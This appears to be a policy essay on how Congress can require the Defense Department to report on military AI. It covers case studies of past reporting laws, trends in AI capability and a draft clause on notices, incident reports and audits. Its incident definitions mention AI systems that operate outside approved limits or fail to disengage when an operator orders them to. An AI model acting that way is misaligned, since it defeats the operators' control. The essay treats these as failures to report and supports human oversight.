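Members of Congress might have a better claim to a required report than outsiders do. Richardson (2019), in *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise*, argues that a committee chair whom the law names as a report's recipient is in the same position as anyone else with a legal right to government information. Courts have often turned away legislators who sue over the executive's failure to enforce a law, but here the executive would owe the document to the chair personally. No court has ruled on the argument.

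The closest court case left open whether members of Congress can sue when an agency refuses to give them information. A 1928 law lets seven members of the House oversight committee request information from agencies, and in 2017 a group of Democrats sued when the Trump administration refused such a request. An appeals court in Washington held in 2020 that they could sue. In 2023 the Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling, but the members dropped the case and the justices vacated the appeals court's decision.

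The dispute lasted almost six years and ended without a decision on whether the agency had to hand over the records. If a committee went to court for a report on an AI model, DOD would probably replace the model several times before the case ended.

### Objecting without refusing

A President can use a signing statement, which explains how the executive branch will interpret parts of a new law, to object to a reporting requirement without refusing to comply. When President George W. Bush signed the renewal of the Patriot Act in 2006, he said he would interpret its reporting provisions in light of his power to withhold information that could harm national security or the executive's internal deliberations. An agency that later leaves information out of a report can say it is following the President's interpretation of the law.

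The pandemic relief law of March 2020 created a special inspector general and required that official to tell Congress without delay if an agency unreasonably refused to provide information. In a more pointed signing statement, President Trump wrote that his administration wouldn't treat this provision as allowing the inspector general to report to Congress without presidential supervision. That reading would have let the White House review a complaint about the executive branch before Congress saw it.

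It is unclear how much these signing statements matter in practice. In 2007, GAO examined 19 provisions of spending laws to which President Bush had objected. Agencies had carried out 10 as written and had failed to do so for six, while the other three hadn't been triggered. GAO couldn't conclude that the signing statements had caused the failures, and agencies also miss many reporting deadlines to which the President hasn't objected.

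Pray sets out how a court might judge a constitutional objection to a reporting requirement. He considers most cases easy. A report on how an agency is carrying out a law can help Congress decide whether to change that law, and he argues that a court should uphold the requirement as long as it has a rational link to Congress's powers.

The hard cases involve war and foreign affairs, where Congress and the President share authority. In those cases, Pray would have the court weigh Congress's need for the information against the burden on the executive and its interest in secrecy. He takes this approach from Attorney General William French Smith, who advised President Reagan on a dispute over documents. Smith thought Congress had a stronger claim when it was considering specific legislation than when it was checking generally that officials were following the law. He also gave more weight to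 narrow requests backed by a clear explanation of why Congress needed the information.

This balancing test would probably favor a request for the date of and reason for each weapons waiver over a demand for every internal document about autonomous weapons. *Guerrero* suggests that courts would be less willing to hear such disputes than Pray expected, at least if the agency had sent a report and the dispute was only about the report's quality.

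Secrecy is a more common problem than outright constitutional conflict. A classified report usually still reaches Congress, but fewer people can read it, and members who read a classified annex can't use what they learn in a public hearing. The President can also claim executive privilege, a right to keep some communications confidential even from Congress. Richardson argues that the privilege would rarely cover an ordinary agency report, because its strongest form protects communications with the President and close advisers about powers that only the President can exercise.

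### Reports that skip the White House

A President may not need to withhold a report if the White House can edit it first. The White House budget office reviews agencies' testimony, their views on legislation and their budget requests before Congress sees them. According to Richardson, the office tells witnesses in its budget instructions not to volunteer personal opinions that conflict with the President's program. This review lets other agencies correct mistakes and stops departments from accidentally contradicting one another, but it can also remove the disagreement that Congress most needs to hear about.

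In 2003, Congress was considering a prescription drug benefit for Medicare, the health program for older Americans. Congress's budget office estimated that it would cost $395 billion over 10 years, while Medicare's chief actuary, Richard Foster, estimated $551 billion. Members asked for Foster's figures, but the head of Medicare prevented him from releasing them. The House first passed the bill by 216 votes to 215, and Foster came forward only after Congress had finished voting. Nobody can know whether his estimate would have changed the result, but with a margin that small it plausibly could have.

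Foster had legal protection against being fired without good cause, but that wasn't enough because no law required him to send his estimate to Congress, and the executive branch argued that it didn't have to provide the information.

Some laws do create that duty and bar the White House from interfering. Richardson found more than 40 such provisions, often called bypass laws. Most cover independent agencies such as financial regulators, which can send Congress their views on legislation without clearing them first. A narrower one lets the budget office review a report on the supply of nurses but not revise or delay it.

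DOD has bypass provisions too. A member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can make recommendations to Congress after informing the Secretary of Defense. Each year, within 10 days of the President's budget, the heads of the military services must also send the defense committees a list of things they want that the budget leaves out. Congress learns from these lists that a service head and the President disagree about money, which the budget is designed to hide.

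Congress once considered making this the normal practice. In 1973, Senator Edmund Muskie proposed that every agency send its original budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time. The White House budget director objected that the President had to speak "with one voice", and the proposal never became law.

The Justice Department was hostile to bypass laws in 1982, accepted them in many circumstances in 1996, and argued forcefully against them in 2008. Richardson thinks most are constitutional, because the President remains free to send Congress a different view. But since he wrote, the Supreme Court has strengthened the President's control over agency heads, notably in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020). Although that case concerned firing officials, not reporting, it probably gives a President better arguments against a bypass law.

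Bypass laws also have drawbacks. Congress may receive a report with errors that other agencies could have corrected. Richardson also warns that policymakers may stop relying on an expert who reports separately to Congress, which could leave the government with less expertise. A law that lets a program manager bypass the White House doesn't protect the manager from the Secretary of Defense unless it also lets the manager report without the department's approval.

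### Total Information Awareness

Congress can also make a program's funding depend on the report, as it did with Total Information Awareness, a data-mining program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for DOD. DARPA started the program after the September 11 attacks to develop tools that could search huge collections of records, such as travel and purchases, for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. Civil liberties groups feared that the government would use the tools to monitor ordinary Americans. The program's director, John Poindexter, added to their concern because he was best known for his part in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s.

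In a spending law signed on February 20, 2003, Congress gave the administration 90 days to report on the program. Without a report, funding for the research would stop unless the President certified in writing that the deadline wasn't practicable and that halting the research would endanger national security. The report had to explain how DARPA was spending the money, when it expected to deploy the tools, how well they were likely to work, and how they would affect privacy. Another clause barred most uses of the tools inside the United States unless Congress authorized them in a new law.

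The administration delivered the report on May 20, the 89th day. In it, the administration gave the program a less alarming name, Terrorism Information Awareness, and said that DARPA was using only artificial data and intelligence that the government could already lawfully use. The report also described the other projects in Poindexter's office.

Delivering the report met the condition, so DARPA could keep spending. But in July the Senate passed a defense spending bill that would have cut off the program. Later that month, two senators publicized a plan by Poindexter's office for an online market in which traders could bet on political events in the Middle East, possibly including attacks. DOD canceled the market within a day or so, and Poindexter soon resigned. The final spending law, signed on September 30, ended funding for Total Information Awareness, and the negotiators who wrote it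 told DOD to close Poindexter's office.

The cutoff had a large exception for work on counterterrorism tools for foreign intelligence, which a classified annex described. In 2006, *National Journal* reported that parts of the program had moved to a research group at the National Security Agency under new code names. Congress had therefore ended the public program while knowingly paying for some related work in secret. Members with access to the annex could still oversee that work, but the program's original critics no longer could.

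It's hard to say how much the report contributed. Many members already distrusted the program in February, or they wouldn't have threatened its funding. The Senate voted to end the program about two months after receiving the report but before the betting scandal, so the scandal can't explain that vote. The report may have confirmed senators' fears, or they may have voted the same way without it. The betting market was part of a project that the May report had described, but it became a scandal only when two senators held a press conference about it.

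The threat to the money had a clearer effect on when the report arrived. Most of the reports in GAO's 1980 study were at least a month late. This one needed the agreement of the Defense Secretary, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA, and it came a day early. One case can't prove that the threat was the reason, but it gave three busy officials an unusually good reason to finish.

### Nunn-McCurdy and the Sentinel missile

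The Nunn-McCurdy law makes a program's survival depend on a certification. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy sponsored it in the early 1980s because the cost of weapons kept rising after Congress approved them. The law requires DOD to tell Congress when a major weapon's unit cost grows too far beyond its baseline, the estimate against which DOD measures the program.

One of the costs it tracks is the program acquisition unit cost:

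unit cost = (development + procurement + military construction) ÷ number of units

The Sentinel missile exceeded the thresholds below in 2024. Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for its aging land-based nuclear missiles, and its 2020 baseline was about $118 million per missile.

| Type of breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline | Sentinel cost that would exceed the current-baseline limit |
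|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | $135.7 million |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | $147.5 million |

Congress added the comparison with the original baseline in 2006. Before that, DOD could update a program's baseline after its costs rose, which removed the growth from the calculation.

A significant breach requires a notice and a report to Congress. A critical breach is more serious, because the law presumes that DOD will end the program. To save it, the Secretary of Defense has to certify that:

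- the program is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would meet the military's needs;
- DOD's independent cost office considers the new estimate reasonable;
- the program matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers can control further costs.

DOD must also find the cause of the cost growth, restructure the program and withdraw its most recent approval to proceed. If the required documents don't reach Congress, the law automatically bars DOD from committing money to major contracts for the program until Congress has had the documents for 30 days in session.

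In January 2024, the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel's unit cost had risen from $118 million to about $162 million. That increase of about 37 percent was well past the critical threshold. DOD then reviewed the program, and by July it expected a modified version to cost $140.9 billion, 81 percent more than the $77.7 billion estimated in 2020. With 659 missiles planned, the new unit cost was about $214 million. That figure includes each missile's share of silos and launch centers, which accounted for much of the increase.

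DOD certified the program anyway. William LaPlante, the department's head of acquisition, withdrew Sentinel's earlier approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure the program, but he also found that it was essential and that the alternatives would cost more. Congress kept funding it, which wasn't surprising, since Congress had for years barred DOD from reducing the land-based missile force below 400.

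The presumption of termination is weaker than it sounds because the department that wants the weapon can overcome it with a signature. The finding that a program is essential is also largely a judgment, so an outsider would have trouble proving it wrong. The cost estimate is a better safeguard because it comes from an office that doesn't run the program, and Congress can check it later.

Programs rarely end this way. GAO reported in 2011 that 47 major programs had breached the thresholds a total of 74 times since 1997. DOD did cancel a few after critical breaches:

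- a Navy missile defense system in 2001;
- an Army reconnaissance helicopter in 2008;
- a radio for ground vehicles in 2011.

Even these cases may overstate the law's effect, since DOD could have canceled a failing program without it.

A breach doesn't always mean bad management, either. The Navy's Zumwalt destroyer exceeded the critical threshold in 2010 largely because the Navy had cut its order from 10 ships to three, which spread the development costs over fewer ships. If every breach automatically ended a program, Congress would lose some weapons it still wanted.

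The law may do more good before a breach. A program manager who sees cost growth approaching 15 percent has a reason to control costs, but also a reason to push them into a later year. After a breach, DOD has to explain what went wrong and produce a new estimate, as it did in Sentinel's review. Members who continued to support the missile at least knew that its estimated cost had risen from $78 billion to $141 billion.

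### Withholding the Secretary's travel money

A funding fence withholds part of a budget until a condition is met. Congress can fence the program's own money. The Congressional Research Service cites, as an example, a 2017 law that required the State Department to send the Appropriations Committees a spending plan before committing certain money for Central America. The department needed the money to do the work, so it had a direct reason to send the plan.

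Congress can also withhold part of a senior official's budget until he complies. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 did this to Defense Secretary Hegseth's office during a dispute over US strikes on boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. The Independent reported that his office would get only 75 percent of its yearly travel money until he gave the two Armed Services Committees unedited video of the strikes. Another condition for releasing the money was a report on what the military had learned from the war in Ukraine, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA requires Hegseth to submit ‘unedited video’ of boat strikes*. The bill also required him to brief lawmakers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Bill Mandates Hegseth Briefings on Drug-Boat Strikes* (2025).

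The fence seemed to get a quick response. In December 2025, PBS's *What's in the massive spending bill giving the military more funding* reported that Hegseth said he would provide video of one strike by the next day. Lawmakers also wanted the order behind that strike. But his promise of one video doesn't show that the committees received everything the law covered.

Six months later, senators were still asking for video of the boat strikes. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would limit Hegseth's travel spending to 25 percent until he sent the unedited footage and several overdue reports, according to Defense News' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*. The overdue reports included the investigation into the bombing of the Iranian girls' school. The committee approved the whole bill 18 to 9.

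This is fairly good evidence that the first fence didn't get the senators everything they wanted. It doesn't prove that Hegseth ignored the fence, because the new demand may cover later strikes. By June, the military had carried out at least 64 of them, according to The Washington Times (2026). The school was bombed in February, two months after the first fence became law, so the fence couldn't have covered the investigation.

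The size of a fence also determines when it starts to limit spending. Suppose the Secretary's office spends its travel money evenly over a fiscal year that begins on October 1. The money would last until the end of June if 75 percent were available, but only until the end of December if 25 percent were. Under the fence for fiscal year 2026, Hegseth therefore had more than six months after the law passed before he would have to cancel a trip. The Senate's version for fiscal year 2027 could affect him almost as soon as it became law, if Congress passed it in December.

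The Senate's proposal may not become law. The House committee's bill has no travel cut, The Washington Times reported, so negotiators would have to agree to one. Each fence of this kind also covers only one year's money, so Congress has to keep renewing it.

A travel fence is attractive because it doesn't take money from troops or delay a weapon, but that also makes it weak. The boat strikes could continue whether or not Hegseth sent the video, and a Secretary who thought a document would be damaging might prefer traveling less to releasing it. A travel fence would put even less pressure on an AI program, because the program's managers wouldn't lose anything. There is no prominent example of Congress fencing the budget of DOD's AI office to obtain an overdue report.

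### When Congress doesn't have the votes

Congress had enough votes to end Total Information Awareness, so the case can't show whether a report would restrain a program that Congress was unwilling to stop. The Sudan Peace Act of 2002, which Pray followed closely as a congressional aide, is a better test.

Sudan's government was using oil money to fight a civil war in the south. In June 2001, the House voted 422 to 2 for a bill that would have barred companies from raising money in US financial markets for oil or gas projects in Sudan. The Bush administration and several senators objected to using the markets for foreign policy. To get a law passed, the House dropped the ban and settled for a report on how Sudan was financing its oil industry, including how much of the money came from the United States.

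The report was a substitute for the restriction. The State Department sent Congress a report required by the act, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on it in May 2003, but Congress did not then enact the market ban. The people who had blocked the ban in 2002 had objected to the ban itself, and more information about oil financing didn't address that objection.

Sentinel's supporters also kept backing it after DOD reported, in detail, an 81 percent cost increase. The law that required the report presumed the program would end, but the missile survived because both DOD and Congress still wanted it. In all three cases, what Congress already wanted predicts the result better than the quality of the report does.

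A funding condition can still make it easier for Congress to get what it wants. Normally, members who want to stop a program have to pass a new law, which the President can veto. Under the 2003 clause, DARPA's research money would have stopped without another vote unless the administration sent a report on time or the President certified in writing that stopping would endanger the country. The administration sent the report on time, so the program's opponents needed a second law to end it. They attached the cutoff to a defense spending bill, which the President had strong reasons to sign.

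## How to write a reporting law for advanced AI

The 2003 clause that threatened DARPA's research money specified a deadline for a report, what the report had to contain and a consequence if it didn't come. The report arrived a day early. A reporting law for advanced AI needs at least those three things. It also has to specify which systems it covers, who checks the facts, who may read them and when the duty to report ends. And it has to keep working even though the technology may change a great deal between reports.

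### How fast a report goes out of date

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate:

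growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

| Interval | Months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day notice | 1 | 1.2 times |
| Update every 90 days | 3 | 1.8 times |
| Report twice a year | 6 | 3.2 times |
| Yearly report | 12 | 10 times |
| Enactment of section 1533 to its assessment framework, June 2027 | 17.5 | 29 times |
| Enactment of section 1533 to its deadline for assessing major systems, January 2028 | 24.5 | 110 times |

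The last two rows assume that the pace holds into 2027 and 2028, which nobody can know. The yearly figure is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If the doubling time were off by 10 percent, a year's growth would be between about eightfold and thirteenfold. Even at the older trend of one doubling every six or seven months, growth would be three- to fourfold a year.

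The calculation shows how different next year's best model could be from the one this year's report describes, but task length doesn't measure risk. A model with ten times the horizon isn't ten times as dangerous, and a model can do terrible harm in a task that takes a person ten seconds, such as confirming a target. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) noted that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because models perceived images poorly. Military AI often interprets images, so software tasks may be a poor guide to it.

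DOD doesn't always use the best model, so a report on one that it adopted in 2025 and never updated might still be accurate today. Such cases may become rarer, though. A May 2026 draft of part of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would set a goal of putting AI systems on DOD's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The full committee approved the bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), but the final law may differ from the draft.

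### What should trigger the report

If a report is due once a year, DOD could field a model in January and not tell Congress until December. A notice triggered by an event, such as the decision to field the model, would arrive sooner, but Congress may not realize it if DOD fails to send one.

A law could require DOD to send both a short notice after each event and a signed list of all such events every three months, even if the list is empty. A committee that received no list would then know that a required report was missing.

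Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress put regular briefings like those in section 1533 into more of its AI provisions. DOD has to give those briefings only when it completes a step. An unrelated provision on software budgets in the House draft has a better design. It would require DOD to send a written update 180 days after enactment and every 90 days after that until it issued the new rules. Each update would include the latest working draft, and if DOD missed its deadline, it would have to explain why. The same wording would suit an AI assessment framework.

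A third option is a capability threshold, such as a score on a test of hacking ability. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* recommends similar thresholds for the government's own reviews of frontier models. Officials would keep the detailed tests classified but publish the thresholds that trigger a review, much as hardware export controls use public measures of processor speed.

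A program can easily evade a threshold by not running the test. Thresholds also depend on imprecise measurements. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model measured at 10 hours might really be at about four or 23. Thresholds also become outdated quickly. If Congress set one at four times the horizon of today's best model, new models would reach it in about seven months at the current pace. Congress would do better to base the notice requirement on how DOD uses a model, and to use a threshold to decide how much testing the notice must describe.

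Drafters also have to choose whether to require notice before or after the event. Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, bases her proposal on the law for secret operations abroad, under which the President generally has to tell a few members of Congress before an operation starts. Her version would require notice shortly after the President approves a high-risk AI tool. The House draft requires advance notice in a provision that isn't about AI, which would bar DOD from reassigning certain cybersecurity functions until 15 days after it notifies the defense committees.

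DOD would probably object that advance notice slows deployment. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus 2026) describes how DOD's January strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" to remove anything that delays AI. Congress shares some of this impatience, since the same defense law created a faster testing route for new software programs. But a 15-day wait could overlap with testing. If DOD took 30 days to test and authorize a model and sent the notice halfway through, the wait would end on the day the model was ready. Emergencies need an exception, perhaps with notice within 48 hours, the War Powers Resolution's deadline for telling Congress that troops have entered hostilities.

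### Which systems should count

Section 1533 covers systems based on their number of users, so it leaves out a targeting tool used by 40 analysts. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to ask DOD how it will assess systems with so few users, and perhaps to require standards for them later.

Deeks would look at consequences instead. Her law would cover AI tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life, or whose unauthorized disclosure could foreseeably do serious damage to US diplomatic or military relations. Her examples include AI that could start an armed conflict by itself and AI whose output leads directly to someone's detention. The targeting tool would almost certainly qualify. But someone has to judge whether a risk is "significant", and that person will usually work for the agency that wants the tool.

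The House draft is more concrete and would extend DOD's weapons policy to AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including target development. This is a big improvement on the current reporting duties, but the word "intended" leaves a gap. An analyst could ask a general office chatbot to rank targets, even though nobody intended it to choose them. A reporting law should therefore depend on how people actually use a model.

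Some officials will find reasons why their system falls just outside whatever definition Congress picks, as several civilian agencies did when the deadline for safeguards approached. Congress could partly address this by requiring DOD to list the systems it considered and excluded, with a reason for each. The list would take little work and give auditors a place to start.

Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, argues that reporting on covert action or war powers assumes a separate, identifiable action, but AI that supports battlefield command may run around the clock and produce thousands of outputs. No committee could use a notice about each one. But even when a system runs continuously, people make identifiable decisions to authorize it, replace its model, or give it a new job. Congress can require notice of those decisions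 and of failures, and leave the ordinary outputs in logs for investigators.

This also keeps the burden manageable. Suppose 60 of the 378 AI uses DOD counted in February fell under the law and each needed four notices a year. At 10 hours per notice, the 240 notices would take 2,400 hours, a little more than one person's full-time work for a year. Review by senior officials would add to that. Congress could reduce the total work by merging reporting duties, since the House draft alone would create a yearly report on AI incidents, a yearly report on deployment speed and a twice-yearly report on the weapons policy.

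### Which facts the report must contain

The easiest facts to report are rarely the most useful. For example, the yearly report on the House's 30-day deployment goal would cover DOD's progress toward it. Congress would learn how quickly DOD had deployed models, but not necessarily how well they worked.

Under Deeks's proposal, the President would have to sign an "AI Determination" before an agency could use a high-risk AI tool. The determination would describe the tool, name the agencies that may use it, and find that it is lawful, necessary for national security and worth the risk. The executive would then have to keep certain committees "fully and currently informed", including by reporting significant failures and changes in how the tool is used. She argues that having to draft these documents would push agencies and their lawyers to debate the tool before using it, as happens with covert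 action. Most of that benefit would come even if Congress did little with the notice.

A committee learns little about a tool from a determination that it is worth the risk. The notice should therefore give test results, with error rates, and list the main conditions that nobody tested.

The law should also cover changes to the model. A vendor can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and the old test results may not apply to the new version. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe (2026)) suggests one way to avoid a notice for every update. Congress would state in advance which modifications are fine, such as security fixes and interface improvements, and which are not, such as adapting the software for riskier uses.

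Basumallik and colleagues propose two additions on waivers to the current 30-day notice requirement for autonomous weapons. DOD would tell the committees when it extended a waiver past the expected date and send regular updates on any waiver with no end date. Suppose DOD waived a review for six months and then extended the waiver three times. Congress now has a right to only one notice, so it might reasonably assume the waiver had ended. Under the proposal, it would get four notices. The extra notices would take very little work, and this is probably the easiest improvement to make to existing law.

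Incidents need more drafting. The House draft would create a department-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident would include an event in which an AI system:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside its approved limits;
- performs much worse in real or realistic conditions;
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

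The last item covers near misses, which are usually more common than accidents and less harmful to learn from. The program would protect people who report in good faith, including employees of subcontractors. If an incident required a department-wide response, DOD would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before it kept using the system.

Members proposed several additions in a package of amendments from the House Armed Services Committee. Representative Ro Khanna's amendment would count behavior that raises concerns about "system control and autonomy". Representative George Whitesides's would count a system's failure to respond to an operator's order to disengage, which is much easier to recognize. Representative Sara Jacobs wanted the program to identify failures in how people and machines work together, such as an operator trusting a bad recommendation. The committee probably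 adopted the package, since the House text quoted by Basumallik and colleagues contains another amendment from the package almost word for word.

All this would mostly inform DOD. The defense committees would get one report a year from 2027 to 2031, giving the number of incidents in each category, a summary of trends and any recommendations. Whitesides's amendment would add a description of each incident that killed or injured a member of the US armed forces. It wouldn't require one for an incident that killed civilians, so a mistaken strike on a school might appear only as part of a total. Congress could fix this by replacing the reference to a member of the armed forces with "person".

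Other bills would gather information from outside DOD. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders, according to Tech Policy Press. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with four cosponsors from both parties, covers transparency, independent evaluation and reporting for frontier AI. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the core of a longer draft bill released seven weeks earlier. Such laws could help with military AI too, since a flaw in a company's civilian model may also exist in the version it sells to the Pentagon.

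### Who writes it and who checks it

A program office has reasons to make its system look good, and a senior official who signs the report may know little about the model. Deeks would have the President sign, or Cabinet members if that proved too slow. But officials can easily sign to say they have read a report, as the certification of the Sentinel missile suggests, so the law also needs a check that doesn't depend on the signer.

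Sometimes nobody in DOD has the information a report requires. Patel cites Deeks's warning that companies may misrepresent how reliable their systems are, or resist sharing their data and algorithms with the government. Although a reporting duty can't ensure that officials know what a vendor's model will do, it can make them separate what DOD has tested, what the vendor has told it and what remains unknown. Such a notice would be useful even if many entries were marked "unknown", embarrassing as that would be.

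Outside evaluators can reduce the number of unknowns. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

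This arrangement protects trade secrets and still warns readers about what they aren't seeing. The law could go further and give the unredacted version to cleared committee staff or GAO. Some vendors might refuse to sell on those terms, and DOD would have good reason to object if the best vendor did. Even full access wouldn't settle every question, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

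GAO could do the routine checking. Its last broad audit of military AI took 25 months, but it could check a random sample of notices much faster. If it checked one notice in five, a program that sent four a year would have about a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of being checked at least once in a given year. That risk is large enough to discourage careless or dishonest notices, if GAO can see the test records and the vendor's contract.

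### What to publish and who should read it

DOD has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A list of a model's weaknesses would help an adversary, and every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. The usual solution is an unclassified report with a classified annex, which the House draft would use for its incident reports. But officials can put everything interesting in the annex.

Congress can limit secrecy by naming the facts that must be public. The numbers of covered systems, waivers and incidents would reveal little about any weapon, and DOD could publish them three months late if timing was sensitive. Dates and general descriptions could go to the committees unclassified, with test details and vulnerabilities in a classified annex. Patel cites a surveillance precedent in which Congress required the government to review important secret court opinions for release. The published opinions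 have gaps, but they have let outsiders understand programs that were once entirely hidden.

Members of Congress and their staff also need to understand the notices, and Patel asks whether they have the expertise to evaluate such information. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks suggests a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with permanent staff and a national security subcommittee. She would like Congress to pair the committee with a full law on high-risk AI, but would accept a reporting requirement if Congress can't agree on that law.

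O'Keefe proposes a support office, the Congressional AI Research Office. It would have majority, minority and nonpartisan technical staff, so each party would have experts it trusted. Some staff would hold security clearances, and members could try out prototypes on the office's secure computers. I find no strong evidence on which design would work better, but the support office has the advantage of adding expertise without adding another committee that an agency could play off against the others.

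All four defense committees should receive the notices, including the appropriators, because the appropriators control the money. One of the four committees should lead the follow-up. A serial number on each notice would let staff trace a single model through its approval, changes and incidents.

### What happens if the report doesn't come

Most of the AI reporting duties carry no penalty for failing to report. Congress could make a missed report merely embarrassing, through the 90-day updates in the House draft, or it could restrict the Secretary's travel money until the report arrives. Restricting money for the program itself would probably work better. If DOD couldn't spend money on using a model until Congress received the notice, the people who wanted the model would also want the notice sent.

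A cutoff triggered by a late report could take a tool away from troops in the middle of an operation because an office in Washington missed a deadline. A grace period and a short written exception, signed personally by the Secretary, would prevent most such cases. Secretaries might sign the exception every time, as they tend to do for major weapons, but Congress would at least learn each time that a report was missing. A President might still object that the cutoff interfered with the command of troops, and the law would be easier to defend if it restricted only spending, not military orders.

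O'Keefe would go much further and ban AI in certain areas until Congress approved each deployment by law. The areas he suggests are mostly domestic, including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops inside the United States. The executive would submit a detailed proposal with test results, safeguards, authorized users and permitted modifications. Congress could make the approval void if the executive broke its conditions. Testing and narrow AI systems would be exempt, and officials who willfully broke the ban could face criminal penalties.

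Under this system, an agency that sent a poor report would not get permission, a stronger incentive to report well than any fence. O'Keefe argues that Congress can't foresee every design choice well enough to write general rules, but can judge a specific system, much as the Senate judges a nominee. He acknowledges the objection that Congress is gridlocked and polarized, but answers that automating the executive without stronger oversight would be worse.

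That answer is more convincing for domestic policing than for a war. An AI system that searches everyone's records for crimes could do lasting damage to political freedom, and the government can usually wait before using one. A commander facing a new kind of drone may not be able to wait. If Congress took six months to approve a military model, the best models' time horizon would have tripled by then. A notice and a short wait seem better for most military uses, though O'Keefe's approach might suit a few extreme ones.

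### When the duty should end

A permanent reporting requirement can outlast its usefulness, like the bimonthly report on Cyprus, but a temporary one can expire just as the technology becomes more dangerous, unless Congress passes another law to extend it. The House draft's AI reports would end between 2030 and 2032.

Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons initially expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit them and hear about any problems they cause. The same reasoning applies to the technical parts of a reporting law, such as thresholds and required tests. The basic duty to tell Congress about new uses, changes and failures will probably need revision less often. Congress could have that duty expire after five years and require DOD to propose changes to the technical parts each year, in time for the next defense bill.

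### A model clause

As an example, the clause below applies these choices to a frontier model that DOD puts into operational use. It is a sketch, and a legislative lawyer would want tighter definitions.

> (a) Notice. At least 15 days before the Department first puts a frontier model to a covered use, the Secretary shall notify the congressional defense committees and GAO in writing. If waiting would endanger lives or an urgent operation, the Secretary may proceed and shall send the notice within 48 hours.
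>
> (b) Scope. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose AI model, or a modified version of one, that its developer released or supplied to the Department less than two years before that use began. A "covered use" is any use outside testing in which the model helps select, recommend or carry out an attack, including a cyberattack, however many people use it.
>
> (c) Contents. The notice shall give the model's version and developer, its permitted uses, the actions it may take without human approval, its test results and error rates, the main conditions in which it was not tested, and any waivers with their end dates. It shall mark each performance claim as tested by the Department, supplied by the vendor, or unknown.
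>
> (d) Changes. The Secretary shall send an update within 15 days after a new model version, a wider permitted use, the removal of a safeguard or human check, or the extension of a waiver. Security fixes and interface changes do not require an update.
>
> (e) Incidents. Within 72 hours after any official has reason to suspect that the model contributed to a person's death or serious injury, exceeded its permitted use or failed to stop on command, the Secretary shall notify the recipients in (a). The Secretary shall send them a full account within 45 days. The Department shall preserve all relevant logs.
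>
> (f) Quarterly list. Every three months, the Secretary shall send a signed list of all covered uses, changes, waivers and incidents, and of uses considered but excluded, with reasons. If there were none, the list shall state that. The Secretary shall publish the totals.
>
> (g) Checks. GAO shall examine at least one notice in five, chosen at random. Contracts for frontier models shall give GAO access to test, billing and usage records.
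>
> (h) Default. If a required document is more than 15 days late, the Department may not spend money on the use concerned until the document arrives. The Secretary may suspend this rule for 30 days at a time by certifying in writing that stopping the use would endanger lives.
>
> (i) Updates and expiration. The Secretary shall propose updates to (b) and (c) each year. This section expires five years after enactment.

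The definition of a frontier model uses age because capability scores are easy to dispute. It will cover some weak models, but a program could avoid it only by using a model at least two years old, which few programs would want to do.

### One strike under two laws

Suppose a unit of 40 analysts starts using a frontier model to rank targets in drone video. The table uses invented events to compare the model clause with a plain yearly report like the House draft's. It assumes that the yearly report is due on December 31 and that DOD meets every deadline.

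| Date | Event | Model clause | Yearly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The unit starts using the model | Notice by February 14: 95 percent accurate on vehicles in clear weather, not tested in dust | Nothing yet |
| May 10 | A new version replaces the model, and the unit drops a second analyst's check | Update by May 25 on both changes | Nothing yet |
| June 20 | A strike in a dust storm kills nine civilians on a bus | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
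| June 22 | An officer suspects that the model misidentified the bus | Notice by June 25 | Nothing yet |
| August 6 | The full account is due | Likely cause, corrective action, and whether the unit still uses the model | Nothing yet |
| December 31 | The yearly report is due | Covered in earlier notices and lists | Totals by category, and perhaps a trend of errors in poor visibility |

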